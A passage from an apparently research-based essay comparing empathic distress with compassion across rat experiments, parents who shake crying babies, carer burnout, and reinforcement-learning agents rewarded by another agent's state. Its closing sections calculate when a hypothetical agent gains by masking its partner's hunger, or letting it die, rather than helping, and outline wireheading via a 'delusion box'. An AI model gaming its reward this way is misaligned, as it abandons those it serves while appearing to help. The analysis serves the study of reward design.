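| Nadolol | 4.3 | Not tested |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats given a high dose of midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, almost never freed their trapped cagemates. They still learned to open the door for chocolate, so the drug had not simply made them too sleepy or clumsy. Nadolol, a beta-blocker that acts mainly outside the brain, did not affect helping, which suggests that the feeling that drives helping arises in the brain and does not depend on bodily arousal.

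The drugged rats were also less likely to open the door again. After an untreated rat opened the door, it did so again the next day in 78 of 81 cases, compared with 4 of 14 for rats on the high dose. If a rat finds it rewarding to free its cagemate because its own distress then ends, a drug that prevents the distress would also remove the reward, and with it the reason to open the door again.

The chocolate test is weaker than it looks because midazolam seems to have increased the rats' interest in chocolate. Rats given salt water seldom opened the tube for it. Midazolam may make food taste better, and a calmer rat may be more willing to cross an open arena alone. The drug might also have reduced the free rats' interest in other rats, because drugs of this type can reduce the release of oxytocin, which affects social behaviour. But Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues point out that other studies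 found such drugs made rats more willing to approach. Other kinds of drug also interfere with helping. *The entactogen MDMA disrupts helping behaviour* (2026, title shortened) tested MDMA ("Ecstasy") in rats that could free another rat from water. People take MDMA partly because it makes them feel close to others, so a drop in helping after an injection does not by itself show that reduced anxiety was the cause.

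### Whether the rats only want company

Silberberg and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2014. Rats are social animals, so the free rat may open the door to gain a companion. It would not need to care about the other rat's distress, or even notice it.

Several results count against the idea that rats help in order to gain company. In the 2011 experiments, rats kept freeing cagemates when a barrier prevented them from meeting afterwards. Sato and colleagues (2015) put one rat in a pool of water, and a rat in the dry compartment next to it learned to open the door between them. When the pool had no water, the second rat did not open the door, although doing so would have given it the same company. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants that also covers rats, describes a version with three chambers. Rats pulled a chain to let the soaked rat into a separate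 dry chamber, even though they never met it.

But the same review describes rats that had learned to free their cagemates and then kept opening the tube just as often when it was empty. Opening the door had apparently become a habit, or rewarding in itself. So a rat that learned to open the door when doing so brought company may keep opening it for some time after the company stops. This weakens any experiment that prevents contact only after the rats have learned the task, but it does not affect the result with the dry pool. The wish for company probably contributes to the behaviour, but it does not explain why water or confinement makes so much difference.

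Another possibility is that the free rat only wants to stop an unpleasant alarm call or smell. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal's group found that 33 of 47 rats regularly freed a rat of a familiar strain, while only 5 of 24 freed one of an unfamiliar strain. The trapped rats gave similar alarm calls in both cases, so a rat that only disliked the noise should have freed either. The free rats may have caught distress only from rats that seemed like their own kind, but they could still have been acting to relieve their own distress.

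The standard experiment cannot show whether the free rat helps out of concern for the trapped one or to relieve its own distress, because it has nowhere else to go. It must spend an hour with the trapped rat in an arena 50 centimetres square. This resembles Batson's difficult-escape condition, in which distressed women helped nearly as often as compassionate ones. An obvious improvement would be a second door leading to a quiet compartment where the free rat could not see, hear or smell its cagemate. According to *In search of prosociality in rodents* (2024), 37 of 80 rodent studies of prosocial behaviour used a helping task, and every one of those tasks involved something unpleasant, such as confinement, water or shocks. Rodent research therefore offers little evidence on whether animals help when nothing distresses them.

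### A middle range of distress

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues suggest that helping follows an inverted U, in which a rat that feels too little distress has no reason to act and a rat that feels too much cannot act. Their evidence for the low end comes from midazolam. To test the high end, they taped the tube shut for 40 minutes and measured how much corticosterone, a stress hormone, the free rats produced. They then ran the same rats through the normal test for 12 days. The rats with the largest hormone response took longest to open the door, and the hormone response explained about half of the variation in how long they took.

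However, this experiment did not trace the whole curve with one measure of distress in one group of rats. The evidence that helping falls at low distress comes from a drug, while the evidence that it falls at high distress comes from a correlation in different rats, using a different measure. On the hormone measure alone, helping did not fall at the low end, because the rats with the smallest response helped best. Helping also did not fall gradually with the dose of midazolam, since rats on the low dose opened the door about as often as rats given salt water. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledge that calming a rat with a drug differs from its having a small hormone response, and that the hormone also rises with pleasant excitement. Rats with a large response may simply have been timid and avoided the middle of the arena.

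Muroy and colleagues (2016) provide better evidence for the shape of the curve. They stressed rats to different degrees and then watched them share water. Rats shared more after moderate stress from confinement alone, and less after confinement combined with the smell of a predator. But the rats were stressed by what had happened to them, not by another's suffering.

The kind of distress may matter as much as the amount. *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors* (2024), a meta-analysis of rodent experiments, found that catching another animal's pain strongly encouraged helping, while catching its fear had almost no effect. The comparison is provisional because it rests on only five records of helping for each emotion. Fear may well prompt an animal to escape danger, even at levels of distress that would encourage helping if the animal were sharing pain instead.

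The evidence that people need a minimum of empathic arousal to feel concern is mostly indirect. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* (2025) reports that adults with brain injuries feel less compassion than healthy adults, by 0.38 standard deviations, and suggests that some arousal may be necessary for concern. But an injury can affect compassion in other ways, and Batson's example of the unconscious accident victim suggests that concern does not always require a shared feeling.

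An inverted U can also arise in someone who feels no compassion at all. Take the man with the weeping flatmate again, with *w* as the weight he gives to perceived distress. Suppose that helping subtracts 4 for effort and exposes him to two more evenings of distress at 8, while doing nothing exposes him to ten. This time, his only means of escape is to rent a room elsewhere, which subtracts 12. His totals are then

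helping: −4 − 16*w*

doing nothing: −80*w*

leaving: −12.

If *w* is below 0.0625, he does nothing, because the weeping hardly bothers him. Between 0.0625 and 0.5 he helps, and above 0.5 he moves out. Only moderate distress leads him to help here, because leaving is possible but difficult. If he couldn't leave, he would help at every *w* above 0.0625, and if leaving were easy enough, he would never help. The range in which he helps therefore depends on how easily he can leave, and the same would be true of an AI system with a distress-based reward. The rats had no exit, so if high distress does slow them down, the cause must be something else, such as fear of approaching the tube.

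### Whether compassion takes the place of distress

In Klimecki and Singer's 2014 study, negative feelings fell during the compassion week, but only to their starting level, so the drop may not mean that compassion replaces distress. In the 2013 study, which had no empathy week, compassion training increased positive feelings and left negative ones unchanged. This fits the view that people can feel sad for someone and warm towards them at the same time.

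Klimecki and Singer also describe a comparison by Engen and Singer (2015), in which experienced Buddhist meditators watched the same kind of distressing clips while using either reappraisal (reinterpreting an upsetting event so that it hurts less) or compassion meditation. Reappraisal reduced negative feelings more, while compassion increased positive feelings more and reduced negative ones somewhat. So compassion regulates distress mainly by adding warmth. Reappraisal may carry more risk for the sufferer, because helpers can ease their own distress by deciding that the person is probably fine.

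Helen Weng and colleagues tested the same two methods in people without that experience. According to Physician's Weekly, they randomly assigned healthy adults to two weeks of compassion or reappraisal training and recorded how much they looked at pictures of suffering. In the compassion group, people who came to look more at the suffering also had a larger drop in the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and arousal. The reappraisal group showed no such pattern. It is unclear which change caused the other, because people may have looked more once the pictures alarmed them less. But unlike the rats on midazolam, which left their cagemates in the tube, these people looked more at the suffering as they grew calmer.

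## What is observed among parents and professional carers

Unlike the participants in these experiments, parents and nurses can often make the sufferer go quiet, and they face the same person's distress day after day. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a baby with colic or an understaffed ward, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and hospital records, in which the effects of distress are hard to separate from those of tiredness, money troubles and habit.

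### Parents who silence a crying baby

In *Infant crying and abuse*, Reijneveld, van der Wal and colleagues (2004) asked the parents of 3,259 babies in the Netherlands what they had done to stop the crying. The parents answered anonymously and returned their answers in sealed envelopes. The questions about smothering, slapping and shaking were listed with 20 others about ordinary methods, such as carrying the baby or giving it a dummy. Among parents of six-month-olds, 5.6% had smothered, slapped or shaken their baby. Shaking was the most common, at 3.4%.

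In Japan, Fujiwara, Yamaoka and Morisaki (2016), in *Self-Reported Prevalence and Risk Factors for Shaking and Smothering Among Mothers*, surveyed 6,487 mothers of four-month-olds and asked only about the past month. Of these mothers, 3.9% reported violently shaking the baby, 2.7% reported covering its mouth, and 5.4% reported at least one of the two. Some parents in both countries probably didn't report what they had done, so the true rates may be higher.

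Far more parents feel an impulse to harm their crying baby than act on it. In other surveys, more than half of one sample of mothers said they had felt this impulse, as did 70% of a group whose babies had colic.

Hospital records also link crying to shaking. Between October 1996 and December 2000, California hospitals recorded 273 admissions for shaken baby syndrome in children under 18 months. Admissions started at two to three weeks of age, peaked at 10 to 13 weeks and fell to a low level by about 36 weeks. Ordinary crying follows a similar pattern but peaks at five to six weeks. One possible reason for the delay is that some parents shake a baby several times before it is taken to hospital with an injury.

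Some confessions support that explanation. *Abusive head trauma* (2010) covers 112 forensic cases, including 29 in which someone admitted to violence. Of those 29 people, 16 had shaken the baby repeatedly, ten times on average, and ten of the 16 said they did so because it stopped the crying. *It's a Cryin' Shame*, a State of Oregon public health newsletter, explains that shaking stuns a baby into silence, which gives the parent "positive feedback". This is a clear real example of the learning that shard theory describes, in which relief strengthens whatever came just before it.

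But ten people is a small number, and someone under criminal investigation may find "I wanted the crying to stop" the least damaging thing to admit. The diagnosis is also in dispute. According to *Guidance for a clinical and forensic diagnosis of pediatric abusive head trauma*, a 2026 review, injuries that doctors once attributed automatically to shaking can have other causes, so some of the California admissions may not have involved shaking.

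### Whether the parent's distress is empathic

A parent can hate the sound of crying without sharing the baby's misery, just as people hate car alarms. None of these surveys measured empathic distress, but they contain some clues about what the parents were trying to escape.

In the Dutch survey, parents who had ever judged their baby's crying excessive were nearly three times as likely to report a harmful act as parents who had not (6.1% against 2.2%). The amount of crying seemed to matter less. Of the parents who said their baby had cried for more than three hours a day on more than three days of the past week, 3.4% reported a harmful act, compared with 3.8% of the rest. Reijneveld and colleagues conclude that the parent's perception over the long term matters more than the duration of crying at a given moment. But only five parents in the long-crying group reported a harmful act, and the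 question about duration covered one week, while the acts could have happened at any time since birth. Parents who have shaken a baby may also be more likely to remember the crying as excessive.

The Japanese survey focuses more on circumstances. The odds of shaking were 1.6 times as high among mothers with money difficulties as among those with stable finances, and about twice as high among mothers with signs of depression as among those without. The odds of smothering were nearly six times as high among mothers living on the tenth floor or higher as among those on the ground floor. This last figure rests on a handful of cases, but Fujiwara and colleagues note that Japanese parents often worry about disturbing neighbours or relatives. A mother who covers her baby's mouth at night may be more afraid of a neighbour's complaint than upset by the baby's suffering, and silencing the baby relieves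 either feeling.

*The Influence of Cognitive Load on Empathy and Intention* (Hiraoka and Nomura, 2016) measured distress and compassion separately. In the experiment, 66 women students in Kyoto who had no children listened to recordings of a crying baby while keeping either two or eight letters in mind. They then rated their feelings and what they would want to do. With eight letters to remember, they felt less compassion, were less inclined to care for the baby and were more inclined to ignore it. Their distress did not change reliably. The extra load made them more inclined to ignore the baby only when distress was high and compassion was low, the combination that led women to leave Elaine.

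The load also made students with high compassion and low distress less willing to care for the baby, so compassion did not fully protect against its effect. Nothing in the experiment affected the students' intention to hurt the baby. Eight letters are a very mild burden compared with weeks of broken sleep, and childless students may not know what they would do.

Studies of mothers offer less support for distress as the cause. De Paul, Perez-Albeniz and colleagues (2008), in *Dispositional Empathy in Neglectful Mothers and Mothers at High Risk*, compared 37 neglectful mothers with 37 who did not maltreat their children, and found no difference in their usual levels of compassion or empathic distress. Groups that small could easily have hidden a moderate difference. *Mother–infant stress contagion*, a randomised study of stress in new mothers, likewise found no correlation between a mother's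 general distress since the birth and how well she cared for her baby, though most of the mothers were healthy and at low risk. Babies of the more distressed mothers cried more, which could add to the mothers' distress.

The evidence supports the claims that crying is hard to bear, that a small minority of parents stop it by force, and that some of them do so again because it worked. It is not known whether these parents shared the baby's suffering or only wanted quiet, so the evidence does not establish that empathic distress causes abuse.

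### Putting the baby down and stepping away

A healthy baby may cry for hours whatever its parents do, even after they have fed, changed and held it, and it may look in pain when it is not. In terms of the condition derived earlier, *C* < *c* + *wS*, no amount of help then lowers the signal, so a parent who wants relief has only the shortcuts left.

The Period of PURPLE Crying, a programme from the National Center on Shaken Baby Syndrome in the United States, teaches parents about this kind of crying. *Preventing Shaken Baby Syndrome* (2007), from the World Association for Infant Mental Health, includes the programme's advice to put the baby in its crib and walk away for a few minutes, which relieves the parent and protects the baby.

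In a trial with 1,279 mothers, those who received the PURPLE materials walked away from inconsolable crying about once every 15 days, compared with once every 26 days for the others. A later trial also measured harm. Fujiwara, Isumi and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of an Educational Video in Maternity Wards to Prevent Self-Reported Shaking*, randomly assigned hospitals in Osaka to show new mothers an 11-minute video either before they went home or a month later. The video explained normal crying, suggested taking a break, and used computer graphics and a doll to show what shaking does to a baby's brain.

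One month after the birth, 2 of 1,058 mothers in the video group reported having shaken their baby, against 27 of 1,597 in the other group. The rate of smothering was 0.7% against 1.0%, a difference that could be chance. Mothers who had seen the video walked away hardly more often than the others (38% against 35%), so retreat does not explain the lower rate of shaking. The researchers think the video reduced shaking by showing mothers the danger. In terms of the condition, the video raised *c*, what a parent stands to lose by taking the shortcut, because it taught parents that shaking can kill.

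The drop may also be partly due to missing responses. Only 47% of mothers in the video group returned the questionnaire, compared with 69% in the other group, and mothers who had just learned that shaking can kill had the most reason not to report it. If another 16 mothers in the video group had admitted to it, the gap would have closed.

Three regions have tracked hospital admissions, which do not depend on parents' honesty. *Preventing abusive head trauma among infants and young children* gives the figures for western New York, where an earlier hospital programme ran. Barr, Barr and colleagues (2018), in *Eight-year outcome of implementation of abusive head trauma prevention*, followed the PURPLE programme in British Columbia, and *Effectiveness of a Statewide Abusive Head Trauma Prevention Program in North Carolina* (2015) followed it in that state.

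| Region | Abusive head injuries before | After | Comparison with other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western New York | 41.5 per 100,000 births | 22.2 | No similar fall in Pennsylvania |
| British Columbia, children under two | 6.7 per 100,000 a year | 4.4 | None |
| North Carolina, babies under one | 34.0 per 100,000 a year | 36.0 | No reliable difference from other states |

The North Carolina result is the most carefully controlled and the least encouraging. Its margin of error is wide, though, and includes a fall in head injuries of more than a third, so it does not contradict the results from British Columbia. Head injuries are so rare that the effect remains uncertain even with 405,060 newborns. The programmes are cheap and probably prevent some injuries.

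In North Carolina, calls to a nurse advice line about crying also fell, by 20% for babies under three months. Parents may have stopped calling because they had learned that a healthy baby can cry for hours. But calling a nurse can also help parents find out that a baby is ill, and some may now assume too easily that theirs is fine.

### Compassion fatigue or empathic distress fatigue

Nurses began to write about "compassion fatigue" in the early 1990s, and the trauma psychologist Charles Figley popularized the term in 1995. The term suggests that carers use up their compassion. In a 2011 chapter, Klimecki and Singer proposed the name "empathic distress fatigue" instead. They argued that sharing patients' suffering exhausts carers, while compassion does not. They later suggested that compassion training might even counteract the first symptoms of burnout.

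Their own evidence came from healthy volunteers who watched film clips. The best-known data on clinicians come from Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety, who surveyed 7,584 physicians online in 2013. Physicians prone to empathic distress scored higher on burnout and on symptoms of trauma from exposure to their patients' suffering. Those with more compassion found more satisfaction in their work. This fits the proposal, but the physicians answered all the questions at one time, so exhaustion may have made them easier to upset rather than the other way around.

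The evidence for workload as a cause of burnout is at least as strong as the evidence for empathic distress. In a study of about 10,000 nurses in Pennsylvania, Linda Aiken and colleagues (2002) found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 23% higher odds of burnout. They did not measure empathic distress, so some of the effect of a heavy load may come from seeing more suffering, but a nurse with eight patients also has less time to eat, sit down or finish tasks. Burnout and withdrawal are linked partly by definition, because the most widely used burnout questionnaire counts treating patients impersonally as one of its three components.

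Shane Sinclair and colleagues (2017) reviewed the health-care literature and argued that "compassion fatigue" is a vague label for many kinds of work stress, with little evidence that compassion itself wears out. This supports Klimecki and Singer's objection to the term, but it also raises a problem for their alternative, "empathic distress fatigue", which still places the cause in the carer's feelings. Antonio Fernando and Nathan Consedine (2014) similarly argued that a physician's compassion also depends on the patient, the family and the workplace. A hospital that accepted the new name could send its nurses on a meditation course and leave staffing unchanged.

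### Feeling less in order to work

There is evidence that clinicians learn to share less of others' pain, as one would expect if sharing it wears them out. Yawei Cheng and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of physicians who practised acupuncture and of people without that experience as both groups watched needles going into people's hands, feet and faces. The people without experience showed activity in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, much as Klimecki's volunteers did after empathy training. The physicians did not, and they showed more activity in regions that people use to control their responses and to reason about others. Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010) found a similar difference in the brain's electrical responses within the first fraction of a second.

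The researchers suggest that this dampening leaves clinicians free to concentrate on helping. A surgeon who flinched at each incision would struggle to operate, and the rats with the strongest hormone response were the slowest to open the door. But neither study tested whether the dampening made anyone a better doctor. It may also have other explanations, since people who mind needles less may be more likely to take up acupuncture, and acupuncturists know that the needles hurt very little.

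The physicians in the 2007 study also rated the needles as less painful than the other group did. That may be accurate for acupuncture, but low ratings may be a mistake with other patients. Kate Seers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 80 studies and found that professionals usually rate patients' pain lower than the patients do, and that the gap tends to widen as the pain gets worse.

Clinicians could underestimate patients' pain because doing so makes it less upsetting to them. But habit could also produce underestimation without any such motive. Kenneth Prkachin and colleagues (2004) showed people many faces in strong pain, and afterwards those people were less likely to judge that a new face showed pain. Suspicion can also lower estimates. When Judith Kappesser and colleagues (2006) told emergency staff that some patients exaggerate pain to obtain opioids, the staff rated patients' pain lower.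 Neither team measured whether participants were trying to protect themselves, and habit and suspicion explain the results without that motive.

### Sedating people with dementia

People with dementia may shout, pace or hit out, and in the later stages some cannot say what is wrong. Doctors often prescribe antipsychotics, drugs for psychosis that also calm people and make them drowsy. In a 2009 report for the British government, the psychiatrist Sube Banerjee estimated that about 180,000 people with dementia in the United Kingdom received these drugs each year, that at most 36,000 benefited, and that the drugs caused about 1,800 extra deaths a year.

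For the patients who did not benefit, the drugs could stop the shouting by making them drowsy, whatever its cause. But these figures don't measure how upset the staff were, and the doctor who signs the prescription may never have heard the resident shout. Too few carers on a night shift, the price of extra staff, pressure from frightened relatives and prescriptions that nobody reviews would all produce the same numbers.

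Bettina Husebo and colleagues (2011) tested whether pain might be causing shouting and other disturbed behaviour in people with dementia. Their Norwegian trial included 352 residents of 18 nursing homes who had moderate or severe dementia and disturbed behaviour. Some units treated residents for possible pain, most often with paracetamol, and others continued as usual. After eight weeks, agitation was 17% lower in the treated units. The staff knew which treatment they were giving, and some residents received stronger drugs that can also cause drowsiness, though most took nothing sedating. It seems likely that untreated pain caused much of the agitation. An antipsychotic might have lowered the agitation scores without relieving the pain.

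## Simulated agents whose reward depends on another's state

The designer of a simulated agent specifies its reward, so anyone can see what the agent gains when another recovers, and can change one term at a time. Nobody can look up the equivalent for a person, such as how strongly a nurse's brain rewards her when a resident stops shouting. Several researchers have built agents whose reward depends on another's state, mostly in simulated worlds of a few squares. These agents helped, but they had almost no other way to respond to the other's need.

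### Changing places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried to stop a robot from harming bystanders that its reward does not mention. Their method extends deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The network learns from the robot's own rewards alone. At each step, the program also constructs an imaginary scene in which the robot and the bystander have swapped places, and runs the same network on it. The result estimates how well the bystander is doing, judged by the robot's own experience. A second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns a weighted average:

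value = *β* × (own value) + (1 − *β*) × (value in the other's place).

The weight *β* sets how selfish the robot is. At 1 the robot is an ordinary learner, and near 0 it acts only for what it estimates to be the other's reward.

In one test, the robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept working, up to 500. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat disappeared, and the episode ended if the robot was harmed. The more selfish robots survived longer because they harmed the cat more often and so removed the only danger. The less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. In another test, a robot and a person collected nine batteries, each worth 0.1 less to its collector than the one before. They shared most equally when selfishness was 0.5.

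A robot penalized only for a cat's distress could end the penalty by getting rid of the cat. Bussmann's robot instead estimates the value of the cat's whole future, which is positive because the robot's own future steps earn points, so harming the cat loses that value. Walking away does not help the robot either, because the program works out the swapped scene even when the cat is out of view. Bussmann and colleagues admit that this requires omniscience.

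The method assumes that others like what the robot likes, but a cat, for example, doesn't need to be charged. Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) relaxed this assumption in *EMOTE* with a network that learns what matters to another agent from its behaviour. If the other agent seeks red pellets the way the learner seeks green ones, the network converts red to green before estimating the value.

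*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compared Bussmann's method with a rival one in worlds where a person was trapped in a vat. In its tests, Bussmann's agent did quite well when the vat lay near its route, but poorly when a rescue meant a detour. The comparison comes from the rival method's developers, but the result is what one would expect if the agent weighs the effort of helping against a fairly weak concern for the person.

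### A drive that includes a partner's hunger

Bussmann's robot could harm or spare the cat, but the cat had no need that the robot could meet. The clearest experiments on helping use homeostatic reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for restoring its body's balance. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out the theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Each agent has a drive, *D*, which grows as its body moves away from a set point, and its reward at each step is the fall in *D*. Food therefore rewards a hungry agent but not a full one.

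Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, added another agent's drive to this one. They modelled their simplest world on Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, which shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low, and a High agent becomes Low with a probability of 0.1 at each step unless it is fed. The Possessor can choose EAT, which makes its own energy High, or PASS, which makes the Partner's energy High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

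The Possessor's total drive is

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + *w* × *D*(Partner), with *w* = 0.5.

Yoshida and Man calculate each agent's drive as the negative logarithm of how desirable its state is, which is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. A Low agent therefore has a drive of about 3.00 and a High one about 0.05. The weighting halves the Partner's drive, so a Low Partner adds about 1.50 to the Possessor's drive and a High one about 0.03. The Possessor's drive falls by 1.47 when it feeds a Low Partner and by 2.94 when it is Low and eats the food itself.

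Without the coupling term, the Possessor has no reason to choose PASS, because EAT guarantees that it will be High at the next step, while PASS leaves a one-in-ten risk of becoming Low. With the coupling, PASS is worth that risk when only the Partner is Low, because it brings 1.47 against an expected loss of 0.29. If both are Low, the Possessor does better to eat first. If both are High, it also does better to eat, because its own hunger counts twice as much as the Partner's. In this one-step calculation, any weight above 0.1 is enough to make the Possessor feed the Partner when only the Partner is Low.

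Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, training 20 agents in each.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive added to its own | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was Low |

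Both agents survived for long only in the two coupled conditions. An agent with affective empathy had to feed its Partner without seeing the Partner's energy level, even though its own reward depended on it. Full empathy made the feeding more selective, as the calculation above suggests.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) found the same pattern of results in two larger worlds. One is a row of five squares, with food at the right-hand end and the trapped Partner at the left. Energy is now a number that falls by 0.003 per step, and a meal adds 0.1, which lasts about 33 steps. The Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it back and pass it on, a round trip of ten steps. In the other world, two agents roam a flat field and can feed each other. Each occasionally has an accident that leaves it unable to move, with an energy of −0.7. Since energy there falls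 by 0.001 per step and the episode ends at −1, the other agent has about 300 steps to bring food. Coupled agents learned to do so, but agents that only observed each other's energy did not.

The failure of cognitive empathy to produce sharing follows almost directly from the design. The Partner cannot return a favour, so without coupling its energy doesn't affect the Possessor's reward, and the Possessor has no reason to act on what it observes. If the Partner helped with hunting and could no longer do so when starving, observation alone might well lead to sharing. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower point that an agent can represent another's need accurately and remain indifferent to it.

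### A hand-built version with the wiring cut

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing choice with a controller that plans ahead but does not learn, so every step of its calculation can be inspected. The planner scores only the agent's own predicted state. The agent switched from eating the food to passing it when the coupling weight reached about 0.91, a much higher threshold than in Yoshida and Man's game. With coupling just above that threshold, the agent's final energy was 0.54 and its partner's was 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 without coupling.

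Sanyal also tested a corridor in which the agent had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the other. When the cost of living was low, a weight of 0.25 was enough to produce helping. When it was medium or high, no weight up to 1 produced helping, so stronger coupling did not make up for a task that was too demanding to complete in time. This resembles Batson's finding that compassionate people also leave when helping will hurt.

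In further runs, Sanyal removed the coupling or fed it a wrong value for the partner's energy. The agent stopped helping in both cases, although its planner and available acts had not changed. The second result is relevant to masking, because a false signal was enough to make the agent stop helping a hungry partner. But Sanyal falsified the signal from outside, and the agent had no way to do so itself.

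### Reading hunger from an expression

In the experiments so far, the Possessor's reward was calculated directly from the Partner's true energy. Real observers can rely only on distress signals. Yoshida and Man's 2025 paper includes a version with signals, in which a fixed network turns each agent's energy into five numbers that the other can see. These numbers stand for an emotional expression. Both agents have the same network, as animals of one species might have similar faces.

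The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder, a second network that infers energy from expression. It applies the decoder to the Partner's expression, estimates the Partner's drive from the result, and adds half of that estimate to its own drive. The average number of steps for which both agents survived in the five-square world was as follows:

| What the Possessor had to go on | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
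|---|---|---|
| Partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Partner's decoded energy, no coupling | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and the Partner's expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and the Partner's decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An unfed Partner that starts at the set point would last 333 steps, so the uncoupled agents did about as well as if they had never fed it. Surprisingly, coupling helped even when the decoder was an untrained random network. Yoshida and Man suggest that this may be because energy in the simulation is a continuous number. If an expression changes steadily as energy falls, even a random network could respond to the change. The margins of error for the untrained versions are wide, around 800 steps, so the differences among them mean little.

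The decoder learns only from how well it reconstructs the Possessor's own energy, not from the reward, so the reward cannot directly distort the Possessor's estimate of the Partner's state. However, the reward now depends on the Partner's expression, which could in principle change while the Partner's hunger stays the same.

### The acts that were missing

None of these agents learned to escape the Partner's distress without helping, but they had no way to do so. The food-sharing Possessor could only EAT or PASS, and only PASS affected the Partner. In the larger worlds the agents could walk away, but the coupling worked at any distance, so walking away brought no relief. Only feeding the Partner changed its expression. These experiments resemble Batson's difficult-escape condition and the rat experiments with a single door.

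The partner's death ends the agent's episode in Yoshida and Man's worlds but not in Sanyal's. This could create a hidden incentive in Yoshida and Man's worlds, because the agent might gain or lose from the ending itself. However, the uncoupled Possessors still let their Partners starve, which suggests that the ending alone was not a punishment for them.

No published experiment seems to have given an empathic agent a way to avoid or mask its partner, though this is based on only two searches of preprints. Yoshida and Man's numbers at least let us work out what such an agent would gain.

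### An illustration: adding an act that hides hunger

Suppose that the food-sharing Possessor, which reads its Partner's expression with a perfect decoder, has a third action called MASK. MASK makes the Partner's expression read High while its energy stays Low. The hypothetical calculation below uses Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward count 1% less for each step it is delayed, and treats the fall in drive itself as the reward. It leaves out the Possessor's own hunger because MASK and PASS each take one step that it could have spent eating.

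When the Partner becomes Low, PASS and MASK both pay 1.47 at once, because both make the expression read High. They differ only in what happens next. A fed Partner becomes hungry again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The Possessor then loses 1.47, feeds it and gets the 1.47 back one step later, slightly discounted, so each round of hunger costs about 0.015. If a mask wears off with a probability of *q* per step and the Possessor renews it each time, the discounted total is

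total = 1.47 ÷ (1 + 0.99*q*).

The same formula gives the total for feeding, with *q* set to 0.1.

| What the Possessor does when the Partner looks Low | Average duration of the relief | Discounted total | The Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | Starves |
| Feeds it | 10 steps | 1.34 | Is Low about one step in eleven |
| Masks it, mask never wears off | Permanent | 1.47 | Starves |
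| Masks it, *q* = 0.05 | 20 steps | 1.40 | Starves |
| Masks it, *q* = 0.1 | 10 steps | 1.34 | Starves |
| Masks it, *q* = 0.2 | 5 steps | 1.23 | Starves |

Masking therefore beats feeding whenever the mask lasts longer than a meal, which here means more than ten steps on average. This is a version of the earlier condition, *C* < *c* + *wS*, with *C* = *c*, so the two acts differ only in the distress they leave. In the five-square world, masking would have a further advantage if the Possessor could do it on the spot, because feeding requires a ten-step trip.

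The ten-step rule does little to protect the Partner. A masked Partner is still Low, so the episode ends after ten steps, but this makes almost no difference to the totals in the table. The reward is the fall in drive, so the Possessor receives its 1.47 when the expression changes and gains nothing more by surviving. Feeding forever only lets it break almost even. Survival time is not part of the reward, but Yoshida and Man judge their agents by how long both survive, so anyone watching the experiment would notice that the masking agent's episodes lasted only about ten steps.

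Even a small reward for survival would change this. With the discount factor above, a reward of 1 per step totals 100 over an unlimited episode and 9.6 over ten steps. Feeding would beat a permanent mask if the reward for each step of joint survival exceeded about 0.0015. The Possessor could still do better by masking the Partner once and then feeding it every ninth step. The Partner would survive but would be Low about a third of the time, and this would never affect the Possessor's drive.

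The ten-step rule would create a harmful incentive if the reward were a penalty at every step for the Partner's apparent drive, which is closer to the distress-based reward described at the start. Feeding the Partner indefinitely would then total about −17, counting only the Partner's part of the drive. Letting it starve in plain view would total about −14, because the penalties stop when the episode does. Masking it would total about −2. The Possessor would therefore gain by letting its Partner die even if it had no way of masking.

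In the main example, masking has a small advantage, at most 0.13, assuming the Possessor finds the act and learns its value correctly. How an actual learner would behave has to be tested, and the closest evidence comes from agents that can tamper with their own inputs or rewards.

### When tampering should pay

Researchers call this problem wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate a wire in their brain's pleasure centres. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that an agent can use to alter its own observations, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out their reasoning. Suppose that the largest possible reward is 1 per step and that the agent thinks the box exists with probability *P*. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*), where *r* is the average reward the agent can earn without using the box if it does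 exist. If *r* is 0.8, using the box is the better choice once *P* exceeds about 0.83. An agent that explores its world can become almost certain that the box exists, so it will eventually use it.

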